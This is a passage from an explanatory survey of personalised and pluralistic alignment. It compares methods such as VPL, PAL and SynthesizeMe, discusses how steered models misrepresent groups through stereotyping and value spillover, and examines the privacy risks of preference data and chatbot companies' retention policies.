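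Using the user's history also increases the second term of the loss. If the encoder's spread is 0.1 and the prior has mean 0 and spread 1, the divergence in that term is about 2.3. With $\kappa = 1$, the total loss would be far above 0.69, so ignoring the user's history would work better. In this evenly split example, no encoder could bring the loss below 0.69 with $\kappa = 1$, because information about the user's type adds at least as much to the second term as it removes from the first. With $\kappa = 0.0001$, the value used for Pets, the second term is negligible.

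On VPL's harder language dataset, $\kappa$ was zero, which removed the second term. Training then does little to stop the encoder from producing a narrow spread even when it has little evidence about the user, so the spread may not be a good measure of uncertainty. The evidence that it can be useful comes from tests on simulated robots, where $\kappa$ cycled between 0 and 1. In those tests, asking the questions that would reduce uncertainty most gave the same performance with half as many questions.

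In the harder dataset, UltraFeedback-P, each simulated user cares about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and always chooses the answer rated higher on it. VPL's developers removed the pairs of answers on which all users agreed. They compared VPL with a shared reward model and with distributional preference learning, which estimates how widely rewards vary across users but not what a particular user wants. The table shows how often each method predicted the user's choice when built on GPT-2, a small language model.

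| Test | Shared reward model | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dog-cat pairs only | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two kinds of user | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four kinds of user | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The shared model's average of 95% across all Pets pairs hides a conflict, because the model gets the easy comparisons right but often fails on the only one that divides users.

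VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of the context answers were deliberately wrong. When half were wrong, the answers carried no information, and VPL did no better than the shared model. But every user in these tests followed one fixed rule, and real people's tastes are much less consistent.

### Mixtures of shared prototypes

PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, builds on an older idea from psychology. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and tends to prefer whichever answer lies closer to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, write user $i$'s ideal point as a mixture of $K$ prototypes that all users share:

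$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} = 1$$

The system learns the prototypes $p_k$ and the space itself from everybody's choices. For a new user it learns only the $K$ weights.

In the mortgage example, suppose the space is a line with the short explanation at 0, the long one at 1, and a prototype at each end. A user with weights of 0.7 on the prototype at 0 and 0.3 on the one at 1 has an ideal point at 0.3. Her squared distance is 0.09 to the short answer and 0.49 to the long one, so she prefers the short one. She would like a medium-length answer at 0.4 better than either, but a method that assigned her to the short-answer cluster would miss that preference.

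But no choice of weights can put an ideal point outside the range of the prototypes. A user who wants a single sentence, shorter than anything at 0, is treated like someone at 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't work for people outside this range, and suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive. The version they used for text is more flexible in another way, since each prototype can represent a preference for brevity on one prompt and detail on another.

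PAL's main advantage is that it needs little data from new users. For a simplified version of the model, Chen and colleagues prove that once enough people have contributed, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes. In the best earlier result without prototypes, it grew with the dimension of the space, which is usually far larger than the number of prototypes.

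One test of PAL used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with labels set artificially so that a majority of users always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter. PAL predicted 92.8% of choices by users in the training data and, using ten pairs from each new user, 91.6% of choices by new users. Li and colleagues' personalised version of DPO predicted 91.0% for users in the training data and 55.3% for new users, while ordinary DPO predicted 58.9% and 55.4%. PAL did much better than Li and colleagues' system on new users because it adapts to them and the other system doesn't. Still, length is about the easiest preference to detect, and the two groups had exactly opposite preferences.

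PAL's results on real choices are harder to attribute to its prototypes. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, PAL beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, which can't represent any disagreement. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators made the choices too uniform.

### A persona written in words

The vectors and weights that VPL and PAL produce mean little to the users they describe. SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena and PRISM users, produces a written persona instead. A language model that knows nothing about the user first guesses which reply the user preferred in each past pair and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the wrong guesses, tries ten random sets of pairs, and keeps the explanations that best predict the user's other choices. The model turns these explanations into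 a persona. SynthesizeMe then uses the persona to select the past pairs that help most with prediction, and puts the persona and these pairs in the prompt.

The table shows how often each method predicted real users' choices, using Llama 3.1 8B. The margins of error are about 4 to 6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1 to 2 points for PRISM.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no user information | 54% | 53% |
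| VPL | 55% | 58% |
| PAL | 57% | 54% |
| GPO | 57% | 56% |
| SynthesizeMe | 62% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, same for everyone | 68% | 64% |

VPL and PAL did far worse here than on their own simulated data. The best predictor was a reward model that didn't distinguish between users. The comparison favours it, because Ryan and colleagues trained it on thousands of ordinary conversations that they had filtered out of the personalised benchmark. But a developer with that much data would have the same advantage. When each user has supplied only a few pairs, learning what people in general like seems to work better than trying to tell them apart. Adding personas to the fine-tuned model changed its accuracy by no more than the margin of error.

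The written persona also helped less than its prominent role in the method suggests. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the persona alone lowered accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 57% to 54%. The selected past pairs alone raised it to 62%, and adding the persona to them left it at 62%. Personas did help the 8B model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, the full method lowered accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 68% to 66% and raised it on PRISM from 57% to 58%. The Chatbot Arena choices are public, so they may have been in Gemini's training data.

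Users can check a readable persona, but it can sound convincing and still be wrong. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate whether each persona strongly matched its own user's statement. It rated 56% of the personas written by the 70B model as strong matches, compared with 46% to 47% when personas were paired with random users. Many of the personas were evidently general enough to fit almost anyone.

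### Borrowing records from similar users

A new user may have no past choices relevant to the current question. Someone who has only asked for recipes has revealed little about how she likes medical advice. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) studied whether a system could fill this gap with other people's records.

Each simulated user's score for an answer was a weighted sum of scores from ten existing reward models that rate answers differently. This gave more varied preferences than asking a language model to play different personas. A single answer won a majority of users on only about half the prompts, compared with almost 90% with personas.

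Each new user had judged answers to five randomly chosen prompts. The system also had a database of 10,000 earlier users, with 50 judged prompts each, and used it as follows:

1. It represented each user by the average difference between the embeddings of the answers they liked and disliked.
2. It found the 20 earlier users whose averages were most similar to the new user's.
3. From their 1,000 records, it took the three whose prompts were closest to the new question.
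4. It put those prompts and the preferred answers into Llama 3 8B's prompt, and the model wrote a reply.

The simulated users scored these replies higher than replies based on the new user's five judgements, though Zollo and colleagues call the gain small. The setting also favoured borrowing from other users, because every simulated user was a mixture of the same ten ingredients. The method poses an obvious privacy risk, since it puts other people's prompts into the model's input whenever a stranger asks a question.

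### What changes when users disagree more

It is hard to say which method is best because each method's developers tend to choose their own test. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets with different levels of disagreement, mostly using Llama 2 7B.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagrees | How often each user sides with the majority | Result |
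|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 5 real annotators | 49% | 81–87% | Nearly all methods about equal |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% | Two methods clearly ahead |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% | Largest gains from personalisation |

The two best methods were Li and colleagues' personalised reward model and a separate reward model for each user. Li and colleagues' model was up to 6% more accurate than the separate models. On P-SOUPS, where the simulated users have opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. GPO failed to learn the users' preferences there, even with more data.

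Personalisation had little room to improve predictions for the Reddit annotators. Dong and colleagues doubt that people repeat their own choices more than 90% of the time. If that's right, even a perfect model of someone who agrees with the majority 85% of the time would be only about five points more accurate than predicting the majority's choice. Simulated users never contradict themselves, which makes the potential gains look larger.

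Dong and colleagues tested methods for new users with 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs per person from PersonalLLM. GPO did best and came close to the accuracy of separate reward models trained on users' full data. Reusing the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using one model for everybody. So similar users' records can help, as Zollo and colleagues found, but one user's preferences are a poor substitute for another's. Even 30 pairs is more than four times what the typical Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' test supplied.

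One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only a third of the time. The shared reward model did not preserve this user's preferences, but a separate reward model did. Li and colleagues' method, which was the most accurate on average, preserved them only in part. Dong and colleagues rate VPL and GPO as not protecting minority users.

Personalisation also affected safety. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained to favour safe and well-reasoned answers and fine-tuned it on individual users' pairs. They then ran RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones. The model's safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% with P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM users but hardly changed with the Reddit annotators. Since P-SOUPS users differ only in matters such as style, the model probably lost some of its earlier training rather than learning that users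 wanted unsafe answers. The test covered only fine-tuning for one user at a time, so methods that leave most of the model fixed may lose less. VPL's developers suggest letting designers list topics on which a model shouldn't adapt to the user.

### What each method has to store

All these methods need choices linked to individual people during training. After training, the methods differ greatly in the size and content of the user model that the system must keep.

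| Method | Kept about each user | Supplied by a new user in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 512 or 1,024 numbers | 2 to 8 pairs from a fixed questionnaire |
| PAL | $K$ weights (two for the Reddit summaries) | 10 to 20 pairs |
| SynthesizeMe | A written persona and some past conversations | At least 5 pairs |
| PersonalLLM's lookup | All stored prompts, with liked and disliked answers | 5 judged prompts |
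| Separate reward model | A whole model, or an add-on to a shared one | Best with far more than 300 pairs |

A developer using VPL or PAL could delete a user's pairs after computing the vector or weights, though it would then have less to work with if the user's tastes changed. Deleting the text removes names, places and other details the user may have typed, but anyone who holds both the vector and the reward model can still predict which answers the user would prefer to questions they never saw, including political ones. The developer can do this even if no outsider can recover the vector. A developer using SynthesizeMe or PersonalLLM's lookup can't delete the text, because these methods put it back into prompts.

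### Is a cluster of users a real social group?

In an early version of *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) say that people share preferences because of similarities in demographics, education or culture. That may be true, but the method doesn't test it. A cluster of people who like short answers might include doctors in a hurry, people reading on their phones and people still learning English. They would have little else in common. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a hidden component can predict choices well without matching any stable value, community or social group.

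A plot of VPL's vectors shows separate clusters for users who care about honesty and users who care about helpfulness, but the dataset contained exactly those two types. The experiments therefore can't show whether VPL would find groups among real users, because nobody knows in advance how many types there are, or whether there are distinct types at all.

Wu and Bodhwani propose several checks, including whether the clusters persist when the sample changes. A developer could split each user's choices randomly into two halves, fit the model to each half, and count how often two users who share a cluster in one half also share one in the other. With two equally large clusters, chance would put them together half the time. Clusters are likely to fail this check if the method first fits a separate model to each user's few choices and then groups the models. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment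 in Robotics* (2026) notes that these per-user estimates become unreliable when data are scarce. Its method instead pools the data within each cluster, then alternates between updating the cluster's reward model and reassigning users.

Clusters should also predict answers to new questions, and do so better than simple descriptions of users or a few of their earlier answers. If a cluster emerged from comparisons of writing style, its members' choices on other subjects would show whether they share anything more. In related work on PRISM, Ryan and colleagues found that the 70B model was 54% accurate with demographic details in the prompt, no better than without any user information, and 58% accurate with selected past choices. As with survey answers, past choices carried information that demographics missed, but that information could just as well reflect individual taste as something a group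 shares.

Finally, developers should check with users any name they give a cluster. A language model sorted the Chatbot Arena personas into clusters with names such as "Curious Learner" and "Analytical Depth", but nobody asked the users whether those names fitted. A developer could ask a sample of each cluster's members what they value and which communities they belong to, then compare their answers with those of people outside the cluster.

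How much checking a developer needs to do depends on the goal. If the goal is to give terse replies to people who like them, the cluster only has to predict their choices. But claiming that a model represents a community requires evidence that the cluster is that community. The number of clusters can also matter. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if a system gives every cluster equal weight, splitting one viewpoint into two clusters increases its influence even though nobody's views have changed.

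The same survey of members could reveal a privacy problem. If most people in an unnamed cluster share a religion or an illness, the system has in effect been recording that trait, although nobody had asked them about it.

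## Does the steered model say what the group really thinks?

A model can react strongly to a group's name and still misrepresent the group. If a chatbot starts giving firm anti-abortion answers as soon as a prompt mentions Republicans, this shows only that the label changed its answers. To find out whether the change was an improvement, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model with the group's real answers twice, once without the label and once with it:

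$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_H^g$ is the real distribution of answers in group $g$, $P_0$ is the unsteered model's distribution, $P_g$ is the steered model's, and $D$ is a measure of distance. The result is positive if steering brought the model closer to the group and negative if it moved the model further away.

A common choice for $D$ is the total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between two distributions over all possible answers $y$ and halves the sum:

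$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

This is the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to match the other. Unlike the alignment score, it doesn't depend on how far apart the options are.

On the abortion question, 36% of Republicans answered "legal". Suppose an unsteered model says "legal" half the time, so its distance from them is 0.14. If the steered model always says "illegal", its distance is 0.36 and $\Delta_g$ is −0.22. Steering moved the model in the expected direction, but so far that it became less accurate. A steered model that says "legal" 30% of the time has a distance of 0.06, so its $\Delta_g$ is +0.08.

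The measure also detects when a model swaps two groups' views, as in the earlier example of the two parties. In Wu and Bodhwani's version, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour an option, and the model reverses the two figures. The total variation distance is zero for the whole population but $\frac{1}{2}(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6$ within each group. A model that ignored the labels and always split its answers evenly would be only 0.3 from each group.

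A model can leave out a minority view even when the distance is small. If a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, but the model has dropped the answer that one person in ten gave. Wu and Bodhwani also want improvements to hold when the prompt is reworded, and steering not to change answers to questions on which groups agree.

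### Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages

Before calculating any distance, a researcher has to get a distribution out of the model. *SimBench* found that chat models do much better when they state percentages than when a researcher reads the probabilities they assign to the answer options. A third method is to collect many answers and count them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared these methods on questions about politics, global issues and books, after steering each model towards a group. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.550 with token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than this baseline with token probabilities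 and clearly better with the other two methods.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied why repeated answers do so badly. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they had it play survey respondents with given demographic details, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of respondent-question pairs. Pooling the answers of 100 simulated respondents gave a distance of 0.46 from Pew's results, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the percentages for the population directly.

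Preference training seems to make models worse at matching a requested distribution of answers. Jang and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training. Its average distance from the distribution they asked for was 0.24 before it learned to follow instructions, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training with DPO, and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

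*BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models described a population more accurately than they simulated it, although models that did one well tended to do the other well. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a large gap between the travel destinations Llama 3.3 70B chose when picking one at a time and the probabilities it stated for them.

This matters for distributional pluralism because users normally get one answer at a time. A chatbot could correctly state that 36% of Republicans want abortion to be legal, and still say "illegal" every time it plays a Republican. A developer could avoid this by having the model state the percentages and then picking the answer with a random-number generator. The repetition is less of a problem for steerable pluralism, because a user who asks for one perspective presumably wants the same perspective each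 time.

### Stereotypes and invented differences

Models that play members of a group often make the group too uniform and too different from other groups, which is called stereotype amplification. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured this by how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. It compared people's answers to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey with answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models that were given people's demographic details. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

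If two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question and their combined answers split evenly, group membership explaining 1.5% of the variation means the groups are about 12 points apart, with 44% of one and 56% of the other saying yes. If it explains 67%, they are 82 points apart, at 9% and 91%. Some of the exaggeration may come from the repetition that Jang and colleagues found, because a model that gives every simulated person their group's most likely answer turns a split of 44% and 56% into one of 0% and 100%.

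Such exaggeration can mislead anyone who relies on the simulation. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the models to choose which segment of the population to target, a common task in marketing, the models chose the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of the cross-cultural cases, they produced a split between segments that doesn't exist among real people. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

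Steering by demographic label may again work worst for minorities. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared how far a demographic label shifts a model's ratings with how far that group's real ratings differ from the average. In models trained to follow instructions, the labels improved accuracy for majority groups and reduced it for minority groups, compared with using no label, mainly in judgements of what is offensive.

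Adding detail to the prompt can produce the opposite error. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, simulated respondents from up to six countries with four open models. When the prompt gave only the country, the simulated differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. When it described each respondent's personality, beliefs and lifestyle, they shrank to between 14% and 59%. The descriptions may explain part of the shrinkage, because Chae and colleagues drew the traits from the same list for every country.

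The detailed prompts mostly did better on the usual accuracy scores, but those scores are not very sensitive to lost differences between countries. Chae and colleagues showed this by replacing each country's real answers with the average for all countries. On the values survey, this produced an error less than a tenth as large as the models' typical error, even though it erased every national difference. Their own measure records only the size of the differences, so it wouldn't detect a swap of two countries' answers.

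Small surveys add their own errors. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 random draws from the correct distribution miss it by 0.115 on average, which is half the error of GPT-4's stated percentages. If a survey reached only 30 members of a group, even a perfect prediction would look wrong by about that much. Chance can also make groups appear to differ. If two groups both split evenly on a question and a survey reaches 50 people in each, the results will differ by ten points or more about a third of the time. A model trained on those results learns a disagreement that doesn't exist, and noise added for privacy increases the risk. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the number of respondents in each group and stabilising estimates for small groups by using information from larger ones.

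### Side effects in written answers

Survey questions offer a fixed set of options, whereas a written answer can change in many ways at once. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test, called a steerability probe, that measures both the changes a user requested and any others. It scores texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas calculate the scores, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. In each of the 2,048 tasks, the model has to rewrite a text to change three of the four attributes.

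As a simpler example, suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality. The user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 and keep the formality the same, but the model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | Distance from the result to the target | $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$ |
| Miscalibration | Error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change | $0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25$ |
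| Side effects | Movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement | $0.3 / 0.42 \approx 0.71$ |

Chang and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.770 for choosing target levels at random. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, but they had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. The lowest median for side effects was 0.718, about the same as in the example, where the text moved as far off course as towards the target. Some of this may be less serious than it sounds, because when a request names three attributes, changing them in the wrong proportions also counts as a side effect.

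When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when it was asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to change them in opposite directions. A group that likes demanding but informal writing would therefore be harder to serve than one that likes demanding, formal writing.

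Rewording the prompt improved only the size of the changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best wording gave concrete advice, such as using fewer contractions, and cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects stayed high with every wording, even when the prompt told the model not to change anything else. Generating four rewrites and keeping the best one lowered this small model's error to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. A developer choosing between drafts for a group, however, would need a good predictor of the group's preferences instead of a readability formula.

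Reinforcement learning had a larger effect, cutting the 8B model's average error from 0.30 to 0.12 in a version of the test with only two attributes. But side effects rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16. The untrained model's side effects were low partly because it returned 13% of the texts unchanged.

GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so these results don't show how well today's models would do. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering still gets worse as requests become more specific. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of fidelity, whether a model gives each factor in a decision the same weight as a particular organisation does. On its scale, 1 means identical priorities, 0 unrelated ones and negative values opposing ones.

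For fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.84 without guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.06 and GPT-5.4 nano scored −0.21. Telling the models which factors had mattered most in the court's past decisions raised Haiku to about 0.63 and nano to about 0.70. The same approach helped little with German consumer credit decisions, where no model scored above 0.21. That may be partly a good thing, because the historical decisions gave weight to applicants' sex, marital status and whether they were foreign workers, and the models tended not to do the same. A developer who wants a model to match past decisions first has to decide whether those decisions deserve to be copied. The models in this study are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

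### When one value spills over into others

Similar side effects occur when developers steer values instead of style. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) used activation steering in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. This method adds a list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal state while it generates text. The team found directions for four values that matter in climate change debates: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations.

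These directions overlap a lot. Suppose the overlap between social justice and economics is 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pushing the model one unit towards social justice then also pushes it 0.7 units towards economics. To cancel this, a developer needs a push $a$ along the first direction and $b$ along the second such that

$$a + 0.7b = 1, \qquad 0.7a + b = 0$$

The solution is $a \approx 1.96$ and $b \approx -1.37$, so we push harder towards social justice and also push away from economics. Pan and colleagues solve for all the values at once by inverting the table of overlaps.

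They tested the correction on Llama 3.2 3B with 200 questions. Another model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and judged which put more emphasis on a given value. If it picked the steered answer 50% of the time, steering had not changed the emphasis on that value.

| | Intended value | Other values, average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
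| With correction | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The correction more than doubled the difference, but mostly by lowering the figures for the other values. The effect on the intended value was small in both cases. Pan and colleagues count the drop in the other values as success, but someone who asks for more attention to social justice may not want less attention to accuracy. For that person, the ideal figure for the other values would be 50%.

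The problem grew with the number of values. With eight or ten values, uncorrected steering raised the others more than the intended one, while corrected steering still favoured the intended one. Telling the model which value to emphasise produced a difference of 16.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from the 14.0 points produced by corrected steering. Combining the two raised the difference to 27.7 points. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the gains were smaller on the larger models.

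### Views that nobody could choose

A model can also misrepresent a group because the preference data never gave its members a chance to express their view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, an annotator who wants a religious reply can only pick the one she dislikes least. Her choice may record a preference about length or tone, but not that she wanted a religious reply.

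Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to express different values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or individual autonomy versus economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular reasoning and autonomy, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets of four included a traditional reply. Making the choice of words more random didn't reliably make the values more varied.

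When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. They then fine-tuned models on both ordinary sets and these varied sets, using an automated judge that always picked the reply closest to a given value. Models trained on the ordinary sets expressed that value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, as chance would predict, even when the replies came from 21 different models. Models trained on the varied sets did so 70% to 90% of the time. Since the judge's preferences were the same in both cases, the difference came from the replies it could choose from.

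Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same set of replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide. The method still depends on which replies the model generates when asked for diverse values, and 40% of the sets in the earlier test had no traditional reply.

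More varied candidate replies also make each choice reveal more about the person choosing. For example, picking a reply about faith over a secular one reveals much more about someone's religion than picking between two secular replies. In Community Alignment, the typical annotator made 67 choices.

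## What does preference data reveal, and who holds it?

A stored preference record usually contains much more than a prompt, two answers and a choice. PRISM, the preference dataset on which Ryan and colleagues tested their personas, is a public example. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a file with one entry per conversation. Each entry holds a participant number, every prompt and reply, a score from 1 to 100 for each reply, a mark on the chosen one, and written feedback. The number links the entry to the participant's profile. A commercial chatbot has account details instead of a profile, and often a much longer history. The table below uses an invented user.

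| Part of the record | Example | What it can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "How do I tell my parents I've stopped going to church?" | Religion, family situation, perhaps age |
| Candidate answers | One advises her to tell them now, the other to wait | Details repeated from the prompt |
| Choice or score | She prefers the advice to wait | What she values, or what she is afraid of |
| Written feedback | "My dad would throw me out" | Facts missing from the prompt and the choice |
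| Account details | Email address, phone number, payment card | Who she is |
| History | Earlier chats about student loans and anxiety | Money, health, habits, and how her views change |

Jiang and colleagues regard the choice as the sensitive part of preference data, because the text in many training sets is public or written by a model. This is reasonable when a hired annotator compares two summaries of a Reddit post. But chatbot users write their own prompts, and in the example the prompt and the feedback reveal more than the choice does.

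### From one choice to a political profile

Suppose a user in the United States asks whether abortion should be legal and gets two equally well-written replies, one in favour and one against. She marks the first as better. If she chose on substance, the record now contains her stance on abortion, and it also gives a clue to her party. In Pew's poll, 84% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. An observer who thought she was equally likely to belong to either party should now put the chance that she is a Democrat at

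$$\frac{0.84}{0.84 + 0.36} = 70\%$$

In the same poll, 63% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats wanted abortion to be illegal in all or most cases. If she had preferred the reply against legal abortion, the same calculation with these figures would give an 81% chance that she is a Republican. The clue is weaker if people also choose for other reasons. If half of all users picked a reply at random, her choice of the first reply would give only a 61% chance that she is a Democrat. Jiang and colleagues warn that choices on politically charged prompts can expose people to harassment or discrimination at work, and an employer who wanted to discriminate might act on a guess that is only probably right.

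Choices that seem harmless can add up to a similar clue. Suppose that on each of many everyday questions, 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group prefer the more formal reply. A guess at a person's group based on one such choice would be right 55% of the time. With 67 choices, the number a typical annotator made in the Community Alignment dataset, a guess based on which kind of reply the person picked more often would be right about 79% of the time. If the groups split 60 to 40 instead, it would be right about 95% of the time. The user would have no way of knowing which of her choices revealed her group. Real choices overlap, since someone who likes formal replies may show the same taste 67 times, so these figures are closer to an upper limit for differences of that size.

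A prompt alone can reveal little about the person who wrote it. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and that older people asked more about elections. But when they grouped nearly identical prompts, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw of participants. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked versions of "Does God exist?". The question didn't show which of them were religious, though their ratings of the replies might.

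### Why researchers want profiles linked to ratings

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through a crowdwork site in late 2023. Participants gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital status, employment and country, and described their values in their own words. They then talked to a selection of 21 models and rated the replies. The researchers asked each participant to have two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

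Linking ratings to profiles shows which groups a decision leaves less satisfied. In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues had samples of Americans choose a single model for everybody. When 100 white participants chose, rather than 100 representative participants, the US sample as a whole was, if anything, more satisfied, but non-white people were less satisfied. A researcher without data on ethnicity would have seen only the overall result. Model rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

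*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, reused the PRISM participants' data because few other datasets have the features that such training needs.

An ethics committee at the University of Oxford approved the project. The consent form told participants that the researchers would store their answers under a number and later publish them. Participants could decline any demographic question and had 14 days after submitting their data to withdraw it. Kirk and colleagues also accept later removal requests and promise to act within 30 days of verifying the person's identity, but they can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

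Before publication, Kirk and colleagues ran software that searched the text for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 passages written by participants, but the researchers read these and found no personal details. The software could have missed identifying information in other passages, since someone could name an employer or describe a divorce without typing a phone number. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants, but the researchers acknowledge that the risk remains, because the conversations cover abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships.

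### What chatbot companies collect by default

PRISM participants knew they were contributing to a public dataset and could decide what to type with that in mind. Chatbot users generally have to read a company's policies to find out what happens to their chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 such documents from six US developers. The documents dated from May 2025, but the analysis also took account of a change Anthropic announced that August.

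| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Offers an opt-out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Trains on user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

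King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. They include Amazon because it tells users of its Nova chatbot that it may review and keep their interactions to improve its AI models. They list an opt-out for Google, but elsewhere say that neither Google nor Meta clearly shows users how to opt out. Only Anthropic and Google clearly state that they train on feedback such as ratings, the part of the record most important for learning preferences.

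Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had agreed to it. Under the terms it announced in August 2025, it trains on them unless users opt out. It keeps chats for 30 days if users opt out and for five years if they don't. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, which users can change to three or 36 months. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for three years, separately from the user's account. The "No" entries in the table have exceptions. King and colleagues found that every developer seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly to investigate misuse or check quality.

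According to Help Net Security's *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way*, a review by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern found that giving feedback can trigger long-term storage even for people who believe they have opted out. Someone worried about preference data is probably safest not rating replies. A safety flag or a legal requirement can override a request to delete a chat, and deletion doesn't undo training that has already happened.

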